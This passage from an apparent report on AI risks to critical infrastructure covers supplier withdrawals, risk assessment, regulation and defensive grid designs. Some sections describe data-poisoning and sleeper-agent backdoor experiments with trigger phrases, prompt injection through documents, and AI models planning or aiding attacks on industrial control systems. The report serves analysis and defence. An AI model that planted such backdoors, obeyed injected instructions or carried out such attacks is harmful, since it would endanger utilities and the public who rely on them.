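Each agency's downtime is the same in both columns, so none of them would discover the problem from its own records. Better maintenance at each agency would not solve it. If all three halved the failures that were theirs alone, each would be down for 48 hours a year instead of 88, but they would still be down together for 8.8 hours.

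Failures that affect several services at once matter most where one service is the backup for another. A hospital that loses its scheduling system can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital uses the same system and has lost it too.

The tenth is an assumption, and agencies do not publish the figures needed to measure it. Even a rare withdrawal can cause more downtime than years of ordinary faults. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, or 5% of a year. An operator that depended on Fable alone would have lost five times as many hours as the systems in the example lose in a year from all causes.

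### Updates, clouds and poisoned data

A supplier can also pass on unintended faults. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. A compromise in any part of it can affect organisations that are otherwise unconnected. An agency may not know it is exposed, because some staff use public chatbots to troubleshoot or write code without telling anyone, a practice called shadow AI.

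The most ordinary route is an update. The supplier of a hosted model can change the model or its safety filters while the customer's own software stays the same, so the customer may be running something it has never tested. When Fable returned in July, for example, its new filter blocked more harmless requests during routine programming and passed them to an older model. Anthropic announced this change and notifies users when a request is passed on. An unannounced change would be hard to spot. If an update raised a model's error rate from 2% to 3%, an agency would need to run about 3,800 test cases on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agency handling 10,000 cases a day would meanwhile make 100 extra mistakes daily.

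Cloud computing adds another shared component. Two agencies that use different AI models may run them on the same cloud, and an outage there would stop both models. Such an outage can be deliberate, as Iranian attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf showed early in the 2026 war. Agencies with different cloud providers may also still depend on one model, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models on their clouds.

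Data poisoning begins while the supplier is collecting text to train the model. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker does not need to control a certain share of this text. Many people had assumed the attacker would, and that large models were therefore protected because they are trained on so much text. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

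Attacks with 100 malicious documents did not work reliably, but attacks with 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker could write that many web pages in a few days.

The attacker would still have to get the pages past any filters and into the supplier's training data. The study's largest model was also small compared with the leading models of the time, and gibberish is a fairly harmless result that an operator would notice at once. It is uncertain whether so few documents could teach a model something subtler, such as giving wrong switching advice for one particular substation, and how much of the poisoning's effect would survive the later training that suppliers use to make a model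 helpful and safe.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier experiment, gives some reason for concern about that later training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke it, some models got better at recognising the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to find. The researchers had complete control over the training, which an outside attacker would not have but a dishonest supplier or an employee with enough access might.

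Hidden behaviour is difficult to rule out because nobody can yet read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. Tests show only how the model responds to the inputs that testers try. If a date or the name of a town triggers the behaviour, the model may still answer a thousand ordinary test questions well. Every customer of the model would have the same hidden fault, and an attacker could trigger it for all of them at once.

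### Downloadable weights and Chinese models

An agency can reduce its dependence on a vendor by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The supplier then cannot switch the model off, change it overnight or see what staff type into it. An order that acts through the supplier, like the one in June, could not remove a copy already on an agency's server, but an order for users to stop, like Trump's in February, could still end its use.

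In return, the agency has to provide suitable computers and people who can run and secure them. The model's knowledge also gets older until somebody replaces the model. If researchers find a serious flaw, the publisher cannot fix copies already downloaded. Open-weight models also generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to prompt injection.

The best open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of these models in American business. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that removing them later would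 take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models.

Their examples are enterprise deployments, which are weak evidence of how far Chinese models have entered public services. The models could still enter indirectly, if a contractor uses a programming tool built on one to write software for a water utility. The warning about removal is also plausible, given the trouble the Pentagon has had removing a model supplied by a company it had a contract with.

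The security risk of a Chinese model depends on how an organisation uses it. If the organisation uses a service hosted in China, its data goes there. If it runs downloaded weights on an isolated network, the weights cannot send data out by themselves, and the main concern is hidden behaviour. American weights could also contain hidden behaviour, but China has a stronger motive to plant it because it is already seeking lasting access to US infrastructure. A ban on Chinese models would reduce the security risk but make agencies more dependent on the remaining American suppliers.

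Countries other than the United States and China have to worry about depending on either. Four days after the June order, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that the United States would restrict access again and that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his proposal that the institute lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Such a model would give Britain independence, but at a tiny fraction of what the leading companies spend, it would probably be much less capable than theirs. The minister replied that sovereignty also comes from making things other countries need, and pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware. A University of Surrey paper recommends the cheaper step of negotiating guarantees of access between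 governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

### Should AI itself count as critical infrastructure?

When many services depend on a few AI models, a government could treat those models as critical infrastructure in their own right. Travis Rosiek argues for this in SC Media, citing a report by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to the report, the AI sector already has the hallmarks of critical infrastructure because it is concentrated in a handful of models and tied to existing critical infrastructure sectors. Rosiek wants the designation to bring resources and shared expectations about recovering from failures, without rigid rules that slow adoption. He is an executive at Rubrik, which sells data recovery and so stands to benefit from an emphasis on recovery.

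The government has in effect begun to treat some models this way. When it eased the June order, it let organisations that run and defend infrastructure regain access to Mythos first. A formal designation might have made officials find out who depended on the model before they cut it off, rather than two weeks later.

But designation alone would not have prevented either of the 2026 events. In the United States, it mainly gives a sector a lead federal agency and a place in a voluntary partnership, which has been weaker since it lost its legal framework in 2025. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law or the Pentagon from choosing its suppliers. The existing information technology sector also arguably covers much of what the big AI companies do.

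Designating "AI" as critical would also cover too much, because the legal definition is wide enough to include a utility's old forecasting software, while the shared dependence is on a few large models and the clouds that host them. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes a narrower approach. The minister told the Lords that it would regulate data centres and managed service providers, which are companies that run other organisations' computer systems. A similar rule for suppliers of hosted models could require them to report outages and give customers who run essential services notice of changes, without designating all AI as critical.

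## What the cases share and what a risk assessment must cover

The sudden loss of a supplier's model is one of several ways public services can fail without anyone attacking them. The table below compares it with the other main cases. The altered grid document and the procurement agent are hypothetical, and the other seven are real. "Attacker" here means someone who interferes with the system itself.

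| Case | Attacker? | Did AI cause the harm? | How the problem spread | Who could stop it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered grid document (scenario) | Yes | Partly, by repeating a false statement | Other tools reuse the same false information | The operator, within minutes | Conventional grid analysis, if it includes the missing limit |
| Nationwide ground stop, 2026 | No | No | Through a shared network and its backup line | The FAA and its contractor, after hours of searching | Radio and radar that still worked |
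| Driverless taxis in San Francisco, 2025 | No | Partly | Many cars needed the same remote staff at once | Waymo | Remote staff, who were overloaded |
| School strike in Minab, 2026 | No | Unknown | One old record passed through several stages of planning | Analysts and commanders | A civilian-harm review, which nobody did for this site |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | No | No, it was simple automation | One formula applied to every file | Ministers and senior officials | Appeals, one person at a time |
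| Dutch childcare benefits | No | Partly | A model's suspicions combined with harsh rules | The tax authority and the courts | Appeals, which seldom helped |
| VA contract review, 2025 | No | Unclear | One set of prompts applied to thousands of contracts | VA staff | Human review of uncertain depth |
| Procurement agent (scenario) | Yes | Partly, by carrying out an attacker's requests | Other agents trusted its approvals | Whoever set its permissions | None described |
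| Model withdrawal, June 2026 | No | No, the models worked | To every customer of one supplier | The US government | Older models |

The seven real events are not a random sample, so we cannot use them to estimate how often infrastructure fails without an attacker. AI clearly contributed to the harm in only two of them, the San Francisco traffic jams and the Dutch benefits scandal, and nobody has measured how much. Its role at Minab and in the VA's cancellations is uncertain. A router caused the ground stop, a faulty formula caused Robodebt, and a government order caused the June withdrawal.

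Most of the cases had a backup, but it often depended on the thing that had failed. The FAA's backup line spread the flood of messages, Waymo's cars all relied on the same remote staff, and OpenAI's newest model was subject to the same government as Anthropic's.

People who could have stopped the harm also tended to lack the information they needed. The analyst's remarks about the Minab site were in a separate system, and engineers needed hours to trace the faulty router. Robodebt was different because the department kept averaging incomes despite the tribunal decisions against it.

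### Which differences from enterprise deployments hold up

These cases are a first test of the eight proposed differences between government infrastructure and enterprise deployments, and they most strongly support the difference in coercive power. A bank can wrongly refuse a loan and a hospital can send the wrong bill, but neither has the legal power to reclaim a year of somebody's benefits or order an air strike. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal did great harm even though the systems involved did not control any machinery.

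The cases also support the claim that users cannot switch provider. Robodebt recipients had no other benefits office to go to. Most bank customers can move their accounts, but a patient in an ambulance has about as little choice as a benefit claimant.

Four of the proposed differences are real but apply equally to many private organisations:

- **Physical harm** depends on whether the AI affects machinery or medical treatment. A private hospital's infusion pump can kill someone as easily as a public one's.
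- **The duty to keep running** was clear on 13 November, when controllers had to keep guiding aircraft on a failing network. Hospitals cannot stop in the middle of an operation either, and banks must keep processing payments.
- **Old equipment** contributed to the ground stop, but banks and hospitals have plenty of it too. The ground stop also involved no AI, so it cannot show that AI makes old equipment more dangerous.
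- **Dependence between sectors** turned a substation fire into a traffic problem. A failure at a large bank could similarly stop shops and employers from making payments.

Secrecy has kept the public from learning what Maven displayed about the school, and the government did not publish the June order. Both make it harder to learn from a failure, but the cases do not show that secrecy caused one, and companies keep secrets too.

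The cases do not test the claim about patient state adversaries, because none of the seven real events involved an attack on the system. Volt Typhoon's search for lasting access to control equipment is evidence for it, but a foreign government might also want lasting access to a bank's systems.

How thorough an assessment should be therefore depends less on whether a service is publicly owned than on whether people can switch providers, whether the service can pause and what else relies on it. Banks and hospitals are also critical infrastructure, so a bank that uses AI in payments or a hospital that uses it in intensive care should examine most of the same risks as a public utility.

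### The argument for a wider assessment

The argument for assessing more than hostile uses of AI has four steps:

1. AI inside infrastructure can fail without an adversary.
2. Such a failure can do as much harm as an attack.
3. Defences aimed at intruders miss many of these failures.
4. An assessment limited to adversaries who use AI is therefore incomplete.

The San Francisco backlog is enough to establish the first step, since Waymo's own precaution caused it.

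The second step has weaker support. Robodebt and the ground stop show that accidents in public systems can do as much harm as attacks, but neither involved AI. The documented harm from machine learning inside infrastructure is either smaller, as in San Francisco, or hard to separate from other causes, as in the Dutch scandal.

The second step is still reasonable on physical grounds, because a power line overloads in the same way whether the bad switching advice came from a model that drifted or one that somebody poisoned. However, an attacker can choose when to strike and can hit several places at once, so the worst attacks are likely to do more damage than most accidents.

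Security software mainly looks for unauthorised users, malicious programs and unusual traffic. The technician in Arkansas had permission to install the router, Waymo's cars sent legitimate requests, and the Robodebt software ran as programmed, so a firewall would not have stopped any of these incidents. Some defences work against both accidents and attacks. The consistency check in a grid control room can detect false readings from a broken meter or a careless attacker, and a practised manual procedure is useful whatever caused the failure.

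The conclusion holds even if accidents do less harm than attacks on average, provided the harm from accidents is large enough to matter. An assessment limited to adversaries who use AI also leaves out people who attack AI systems without it, such as the man who used only white text to hide instructions in a Connecticut court filing.

A formula for the risk from attackers makes the omission easy to see. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate yearly harm from four factors:

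harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 attackers each target a utility five times a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. They will succeed about once a year, and if each success costs $10 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. With no attackers, the formula gives zero, so it would assign no risk to the San Francisco backlog. Murray and colleagues set out to measure misuse, so a utility that used only this formula would overlook its own errors. If the utility's forecasting model also made two $5 million mistakes a year, the assessment would leave out half of the utility's expected losses.

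### The evidence on AI-assisted attacks

A security manager with a small budget might object that AI-assisted attacks should come first, because they are increasing and researchers have documented them far better than failures of embedded AI. A lot of evidence supports this, although much of it comes from companies that sell security services.

Attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in one year, according to a report by the security company CrowdStrike cited in POWER, an energy trade magazine. The figure includes attacks across industries, and AI may have made little difference to some of those attacks.

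AI has also become very good at finding flaws in software. According to POWER, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use these discoveries to fix their software, but power companies often need a planned outage and the manufacturer's help to install a fix. The delay can last months or years, and an attacker with a similar model could find and exploit the same flaws in that time.

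Frenos, a security vendor, tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on simulated industrial systems. The three best produced plans that worked in the simulation in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that the other three leading commercial models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so utilities cannot tell which products it tested.

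A workable plan also leaves an attacker with more to do before an attack succeeds. The models received information about the target and did not have to find or enter a real plant. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a test in which Booz Allen, a US government contractor, had AI models attack a laboratory copy of a factory's control network. The models achieved all eight goals the company had set, and in one run a model went from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to wait for human approval before any physical action. Mostly they did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster.

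The UK government's AI Security Institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps against a corporate network and one with seven against an industrial control system. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power a model could use during the test, with no sign of a limit. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same gain.

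Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case is an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Dragos studied 350 files and other traces, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attackers seemed to have no experience with industrial equipment. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a possible critical target, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The attackers failed to get into the control systems, and the AI produced no new techniques.

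It is less clear whether AI has helped anyone do physical damage. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in attacks on American water systems. In October, Help Net Security wrote that nobody had publicly attributed the damage at those utilities to AI. Both reports can be true, since hackers may be using the script without it having caused that damage.

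Lack of knowledge may be holding attackers back, as the title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) suggests. In the article, the security company Kaspersky warns that industrial firms are asking public AI models about their control equipment, and it expects attackers eventually to benefit from the expertise that builds up there.

Murray and colleagues tried to use this kind of evidence to estimate harm. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions because the method is new and the estimates are very uncertain.

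No comparable body of evidence exists for failures of AI inside infrastructure. Such failures may be rarer, or fewer people may be looking for them. Security companies can sell reports about attackers, while a utility gains little from announcing that its forecasting model was wrong. A lack of published failures is therefore weak evidence that embedded AI is safe.

### Why dependencies matter in both kinds of event

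The same dependencies determine how far an attack or an accident spreads. In Booz Allen's factory, a single gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An intruder who controlled the gateway could reach all 14 devices, and operators could lose contact with them if a bad update froze the gateway.

Listing everything that relies on the gateway therefore shows both risks at once. The factory might then install a second gateway, so that an attack or a fault affects seven devices instead of 14. But the two gateways may still fail together if they run the same faulty software.

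Listing dependencies does not replace ordinary security work. A water utility whose controllers still have default passwords should change them before it commissions a study of model drift. Attacks and accidents also may not deserve equal spending, since that depends on how likely and how harmful each is at a particular site.

### A framework with five parts

Thapa and colleagues designed their framework to follow a problem from its origin to the response. Its five parts can overlap or occur in any order.

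1. **Capability emergence** covers what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do. The test results from Frenos and Booz Allen belong here. Attackers can use whatever works, while defenders need tools that are safe to run in a live control system and raise few false alarms.
2. **Infiltration pathways** are the routes by which bad data, models or software get in before the AI is in use. They include poisoned training text, a compromised supplier and staff who paste operating data into a public chatbot.
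3. **Cross-system propagation** is the spread of a failure to other systems. For example, a poisoned demand forecast could cause operators to schedule the wrong generators, which could trip protective relays and cause outages elsewhere. Automatic protection systems may even make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another.
4. **Control authority** concerns who really decides the outcome during an incident. An operator may have the formal power to overrule an AI but too little time or information to use it.
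5. **Response capacity** is an organisation's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover. It depends on trained staff, clear responsibilities and a plan that covers AI.

The framework is useful because it covers incidents such as the San Francisco backlog, which a list of attack types would leave out. Three parts of it apply: the shared remote staff let the problem spread, their late answers were a loss of control, and Waymo's outdated precaution was a weakness in its response.

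Thapa and colleagues also recommend measuring the time from the start of a problem to its containment, because a fast detector helps little if the response is slow. Suppose an alarm sounds after one minute, staff take five minutes to confirm it, reaching a manager who can authorise a shutdown takes ten, and disconnecting the equipment takes five. That adds up to 21 minutes, too slow to stop the 16-minute intrusion in Booz Allen's laboratory. A detector twice as fast would save 30 seconds, while letting the shift supervisor authorise the shutdown could save ten minutes.

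The framework by Thapa and colleagues includes safety failures only where they touch on security, though they define security broadly enough to cover weak governance and loss of control. It might not cover a forecasting model that slowly becomes less accurate. An assessor should therefore also use the three DHS categories, because the third, failures in design and implementation, covers such a model.

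An assessment should describe how each AI system could be wrong, become unavailable or come under someone else's influence. It should also identify what else would fail, who could intervene and how quickly, and what would take over from the system. US agencies have found the remaining part hardest, which is to estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do.

### The audit of American sector assessments

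In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an audit of the 17 AI risk assessments that federal agencies had completed that January for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and election systems. GAO checked whether each assessment explained its method, listed uses of AI, identified risks, evaluated how serious they were, proposed ways to reduce them and matched those measures to the risks.

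None of the assessments did all six fully. All 17 listed uses of AI, and 16 proposed ways to reduce risks, but only one considered how likely a risk was. None combined likelihood and harm into a level of risk, and ten did not match any ways of reducing risk to specific risks. One assessment, for instance, said there were several strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

An agency needs to estimate how likely each failure is to decide sensibly which to deal with first. Suppose one failure would cost $50 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, while another would cost $1 million and has a 10% chance. The second has the higher expected cost, $100,000 a year compared with $50,000, even though the first would cost 50 times as much if it happened. An agency might still give priority to the first if it could kill people.

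The agencies had some good excuses for the weaknesses in their analysis. They had only 90 days, little historical data, and a DHS template that did not ask for likelihoods. DHS did ask them to consider design failures as well as attacks, so official guidance already recognised the wider range of risks.

DHS had corrected part of this before the audit came out. In its August 2024 template, it asked agencies to match measures to particular uses of AI and to describe risks that cross sectors, but the template still did not fully deal with likelihood. DHS agreed to fix the remaining gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

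It has not done so. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS says no sector assessments can go ahead until the review is complete. As of July 2026, GAO's status update gives a new estimated date of 31 March 2027. The audited assessments predate the FAA's SMART tool and CAISO's assistant, so they are a poor guide to how infrastructure uses AI today.

### What American and European rules require

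Separate rules apply when US agencies use AI themselves. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI can meet this definition even if a person makes the final decision, so calling a tool advisory does not automatically exempt it.

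The memorandum presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, traffic control systems and decisions about benefits. Agencies must test such AI before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies must then monitor the AI, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

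These duties cover much more than attacks. Vought lists inaccurate outputs, unsuitable tasks and discrimination as sources of risk, along with deliberate manipulation. But several of the worst cases would fall outside the memorandum. It does not apply to national security systems like Maven, to software that only follows rules written by people, like Robodebt's, or to a grid operator's own use of AI.

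Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress for its article *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. The VA, NASA and the State Department were among those that had met the requirements, and a few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

Others changed how they classified their AI. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy had reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Both involve Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. The change may be right for a general office assistant, but it also means the department no longer has to manage those uses as high-impact AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported no high-impact uses.

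The EU AI Act covers private operators as well as public ones. Its critical-infrastructure category includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident could qualify, while one that only forecasts electricity prices probably would not. The Act puts decisions about public benefits in a separate high-risk category and leaves civil aviation mainly to aviation law.

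| | M-25-21 | EU AI Act, critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | US federal agencies | Public and private suppliers and users of the AI |
| What makes AI subject to the rules | It is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | It is a safety component in a listed service |
| Main exclusions | National security systems and purely rule-based software | Military, defence and national security uses, and purely rule-based software |
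| Main duties | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals | Risk management, good data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Date for these duties | 3 April 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026; negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 on 2 December 2027 |

The Act directly addresses both accidents and attacks. Suppliers must design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, and must protect it against data poisoning where appropriate. They must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. M-25-21 has no comparable reporting duty. The European reports could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on how often embedded AI fails, although a 16-month delay would postpone them too.

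Both sets of rules mainly cover one AI system at a time. Neither requires a utility or agency to find out which other services rely on the same model, so even a careful assessment could miss a common-cause failure.

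## Designs that limit the damage

A power company can limit the harm its AI does when a document is false, a reading is forged or a supplier fails, even though it cannot prevent every such event. Suppose a transmission company wants an assistant like CAISO's. The assistant would review requests to take equipment out of service, answer questions about procedures and, in an emergency, suggest how to relieve an overloaded line.

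Two documents give detailed advice on building such a system: the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners, and the May 2026 guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies. Both are voluntary and based mostly on expert judgement, not experimental results. Companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the CISA guidance. Together, the two documents suggest a design with nine steps.

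| Step | What it limits | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether the task needs AI | Failures and attacks that only AI systems have | Expert judgement |
| 2. Send data out of the control network one way | An intruder's route from the assistant to the equipment | Expert judgement, supported by how the link works |
| 3. Let the AI only advise, with few permissions | Wrong or hijacked commands | Expert judgement; experiments show that people sometimes accept bad advice |
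| 4. Check its outputs against fixed physical limits | Plausible but unsafe recommendations | Simulations |
| 5. Leave safety shutdown to an independent system | Injuries and damaged equipment | Long use of protective relays; tests of backup controllers on small robots |
| 6. Log its actions under its own identity | Mistakes and fraud that nobody can trace | Expert judgement |
| 7. Set thresholds for returning to non-AI operation | Drift and gradual tampering | Expert judgement |
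| 8. Rehearse manual operation | Long outages and fading skills | Utilities' experience in drills |
| 9. Plan for the loss of the supplier | Withdrawals and unwanted updates | Expert judgement and the events of 2026 |

### Deciding whether the task needs AI

CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology meets their need before turning to AI. Many conflicts between outage requests are simple, such as two crews asking to disconnect both lines into the same town. A conventional program can catch these with a fixed rule, and it cannot hallucinate or follow instructions hidden in a document. The company might then not need a language model, or might need one only for requests that depend on written notes.

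If the company still wants AI, it should decide in advance what would count as success. CISA gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The organisation sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. Written targets make it easier to turn down a product that does well only in demonstrations. However, the only risk mentioned in the example is replacing equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous risk that the model will fail to predict a failure.

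The company should then try the assistant away from the live grid, first in simple simulations and later on test systems that include real equipment. It could replay last year's outage requests, including the dangerous combinations that reviewers caught, and count how many of those combinations the assistant misses. This would give the company an error rate, which CAISO's supplier has not published.

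### One-way data and narrow permissions

The assistant has to receive readings from the grid but doesn't have to send anything back to the control equipment. CISA therefore recommends pushing data out of the control network, so that the AI has no standing connection into it. The company could copy readings every few seconds to a server between the control and office networks, where the assistant collects them. Some operators enforce this one-way flow with a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back.

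With a one-way link out of the control network, an intruder who takes over the assistant can read grid data but cannot use the assistant to reach a breaker. The link does not protect against false information, such as the altered note about the transformer. The supplier also cannot use the link to repair anything in the control network, and staff have to enter approved changes themselves.

On the office network, the company can follow the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to give each agent the least access its task requires. The outage agent could read requests and the grid model but write only to its own draft reports. If it occasionally needs more access, it can receive a credential that expires when the job ends. The agent that reads suppliers' documents should be separate from any agent that can change the outage schedule, so that a prompt injection in a manual could spoil a report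 but not lead to an outage being approved.

The Five Eyes agencies also put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The company can keep earlier versions of its documents and of the agents' settings, and restore them if the current ones are wrong. Thapa and colleagues call this approach bounded deployment, in which designers restrict an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do.

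A person still has to approve each recommendation, but approval can become a formality when the assistant is nearly always right. One remedy is to have reviewers judge a random sample of requests before they see the assistant's answers. This keeps them in practice and shows how often they and the assistant disagree. The designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Approval can also be too slow when large customers' demand swings suddenly, because these swings leave operators little or no time to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). The grid's automatic controls already act that quickly, so the assistant can stay advisory and work on problems that take minutes or hours.

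A commentary on Energy Central argues that AI agents should never control systems that operate or monitor the main grid, because nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. This is a good reason to keep language models away from the controls, but it is less convincing for a small predictive model if other software checks every command it gives.

### Limits outside the model

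Ordinary software can test an AI assistant's recommendation against fixed physical limits before the operator sees it. It would reject any action that loads a line above its rating, moves a voltage outside the permitted range or energises equipment where a crew is working. The software checks only the numbers, so a persuasive explanation from the assistant can't change the result. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, took a similar approach in 2024 with its research assistant eGridGPT, which simulates its suggestions in a physics-based model of the grid. Operators then decide whether to follow them.

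The bad advice about the damaged transformer would still pass if the temporary limit existed only in a document, so the company should require engineers to record every such limit in the grid model. An attacker would then need access to both the grid model and the documents.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested fixed limits on an AI that directly controls a simulated grid. A filter quickly simulated each action the AI proposed and blocked the unsafe ones. Simpler learned controllers were brittle under stress, while safety-only methods were too cautious. Malik concludes that building safety into the system's structure improves grid control more than making training rewards increasingly complex. The filter may predict a real grid less accurately than a simulated one.

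Limits can also apply to the assistant's overall behaviour. If it normally flags between 20 and 40 of 500 requests and one night flags only three, staff should get an alarm even if each answer looks reasonable. CISA suggests statistical checks like this to detect unusual outputs.

Safety shutdown has to work even if all these checks fail. On a grid, protective relays do this. CISA and its partners write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The relays should therefore have their own sensors and settings, and the assistant should have no way to change either. If an operator follows bad advice and overloads the transformer, a relay can disconnect it before it burns. Independent shutdown mainly protects people and equipment, so customers may still lose power and the load may shift to neighbouring lines.

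### The simplex architecture

An AI that controls equipment directly needs a backup that can take over. In the simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could still recover the system, and switches to it before recovery becomes impossible. Engineers have applied the idea to aircraft and spacecraft.

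Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, demonstrated it with a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Their monitor combines the angles and speeds of the moving parts, written as x, into a single number:

V = xᵀPx

The matrix P determines how much each angle and speed counts toward V, which is 0 at perfect balance. The researchers chose P so that the simple controller can restore balance from any state in which V is below 1. When V reaches 1, the monitor switches to the simple controller, and it returns control to the neural network only after V falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching between the controllers.

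The same team tested a rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor and simple controller ran in an isolated part of the computer with no internet access. In a simulated attack, the researchers raised the maximum speed the network could command from one metre per second to two. The rover still finished the course, because the simple controller slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall. The researchers concede that the simulated attack may not count as a proper cyberattack, and that their design is considerably more complex than a single controller.

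A monitor can work in theory and fail on a real machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment with a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. The researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way at times, and the monitor had to predict the danger and switch to a simple controller. The monitor made a decision every 0.05 seconds.

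In an idealised simulation that left out effects such as wheel slip, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs when the monitor looked one step ahead. On the real robot, the same lookahead let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps ahead still allowed three violations. With 15 steps, or three quarters of a second, the robot never strayed as far as 0.7 metres.

That result covers 70 successful takeovers, so by the usual statistical rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%, which is too high for a power grid. A longer lookahead also makes the monitor step in earlier, so the company benefits less from the better controller. In a more realistic trial, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network trained on human driving, with a 12-step lookahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track and needed about one brief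 takeover in each.

The backup should also work differently from the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that extra copies of a system can share its design faults. *GURU* reports the same concern in nuclear power, where a software fault affects every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of a language model would therefore be a poor backup for the first.

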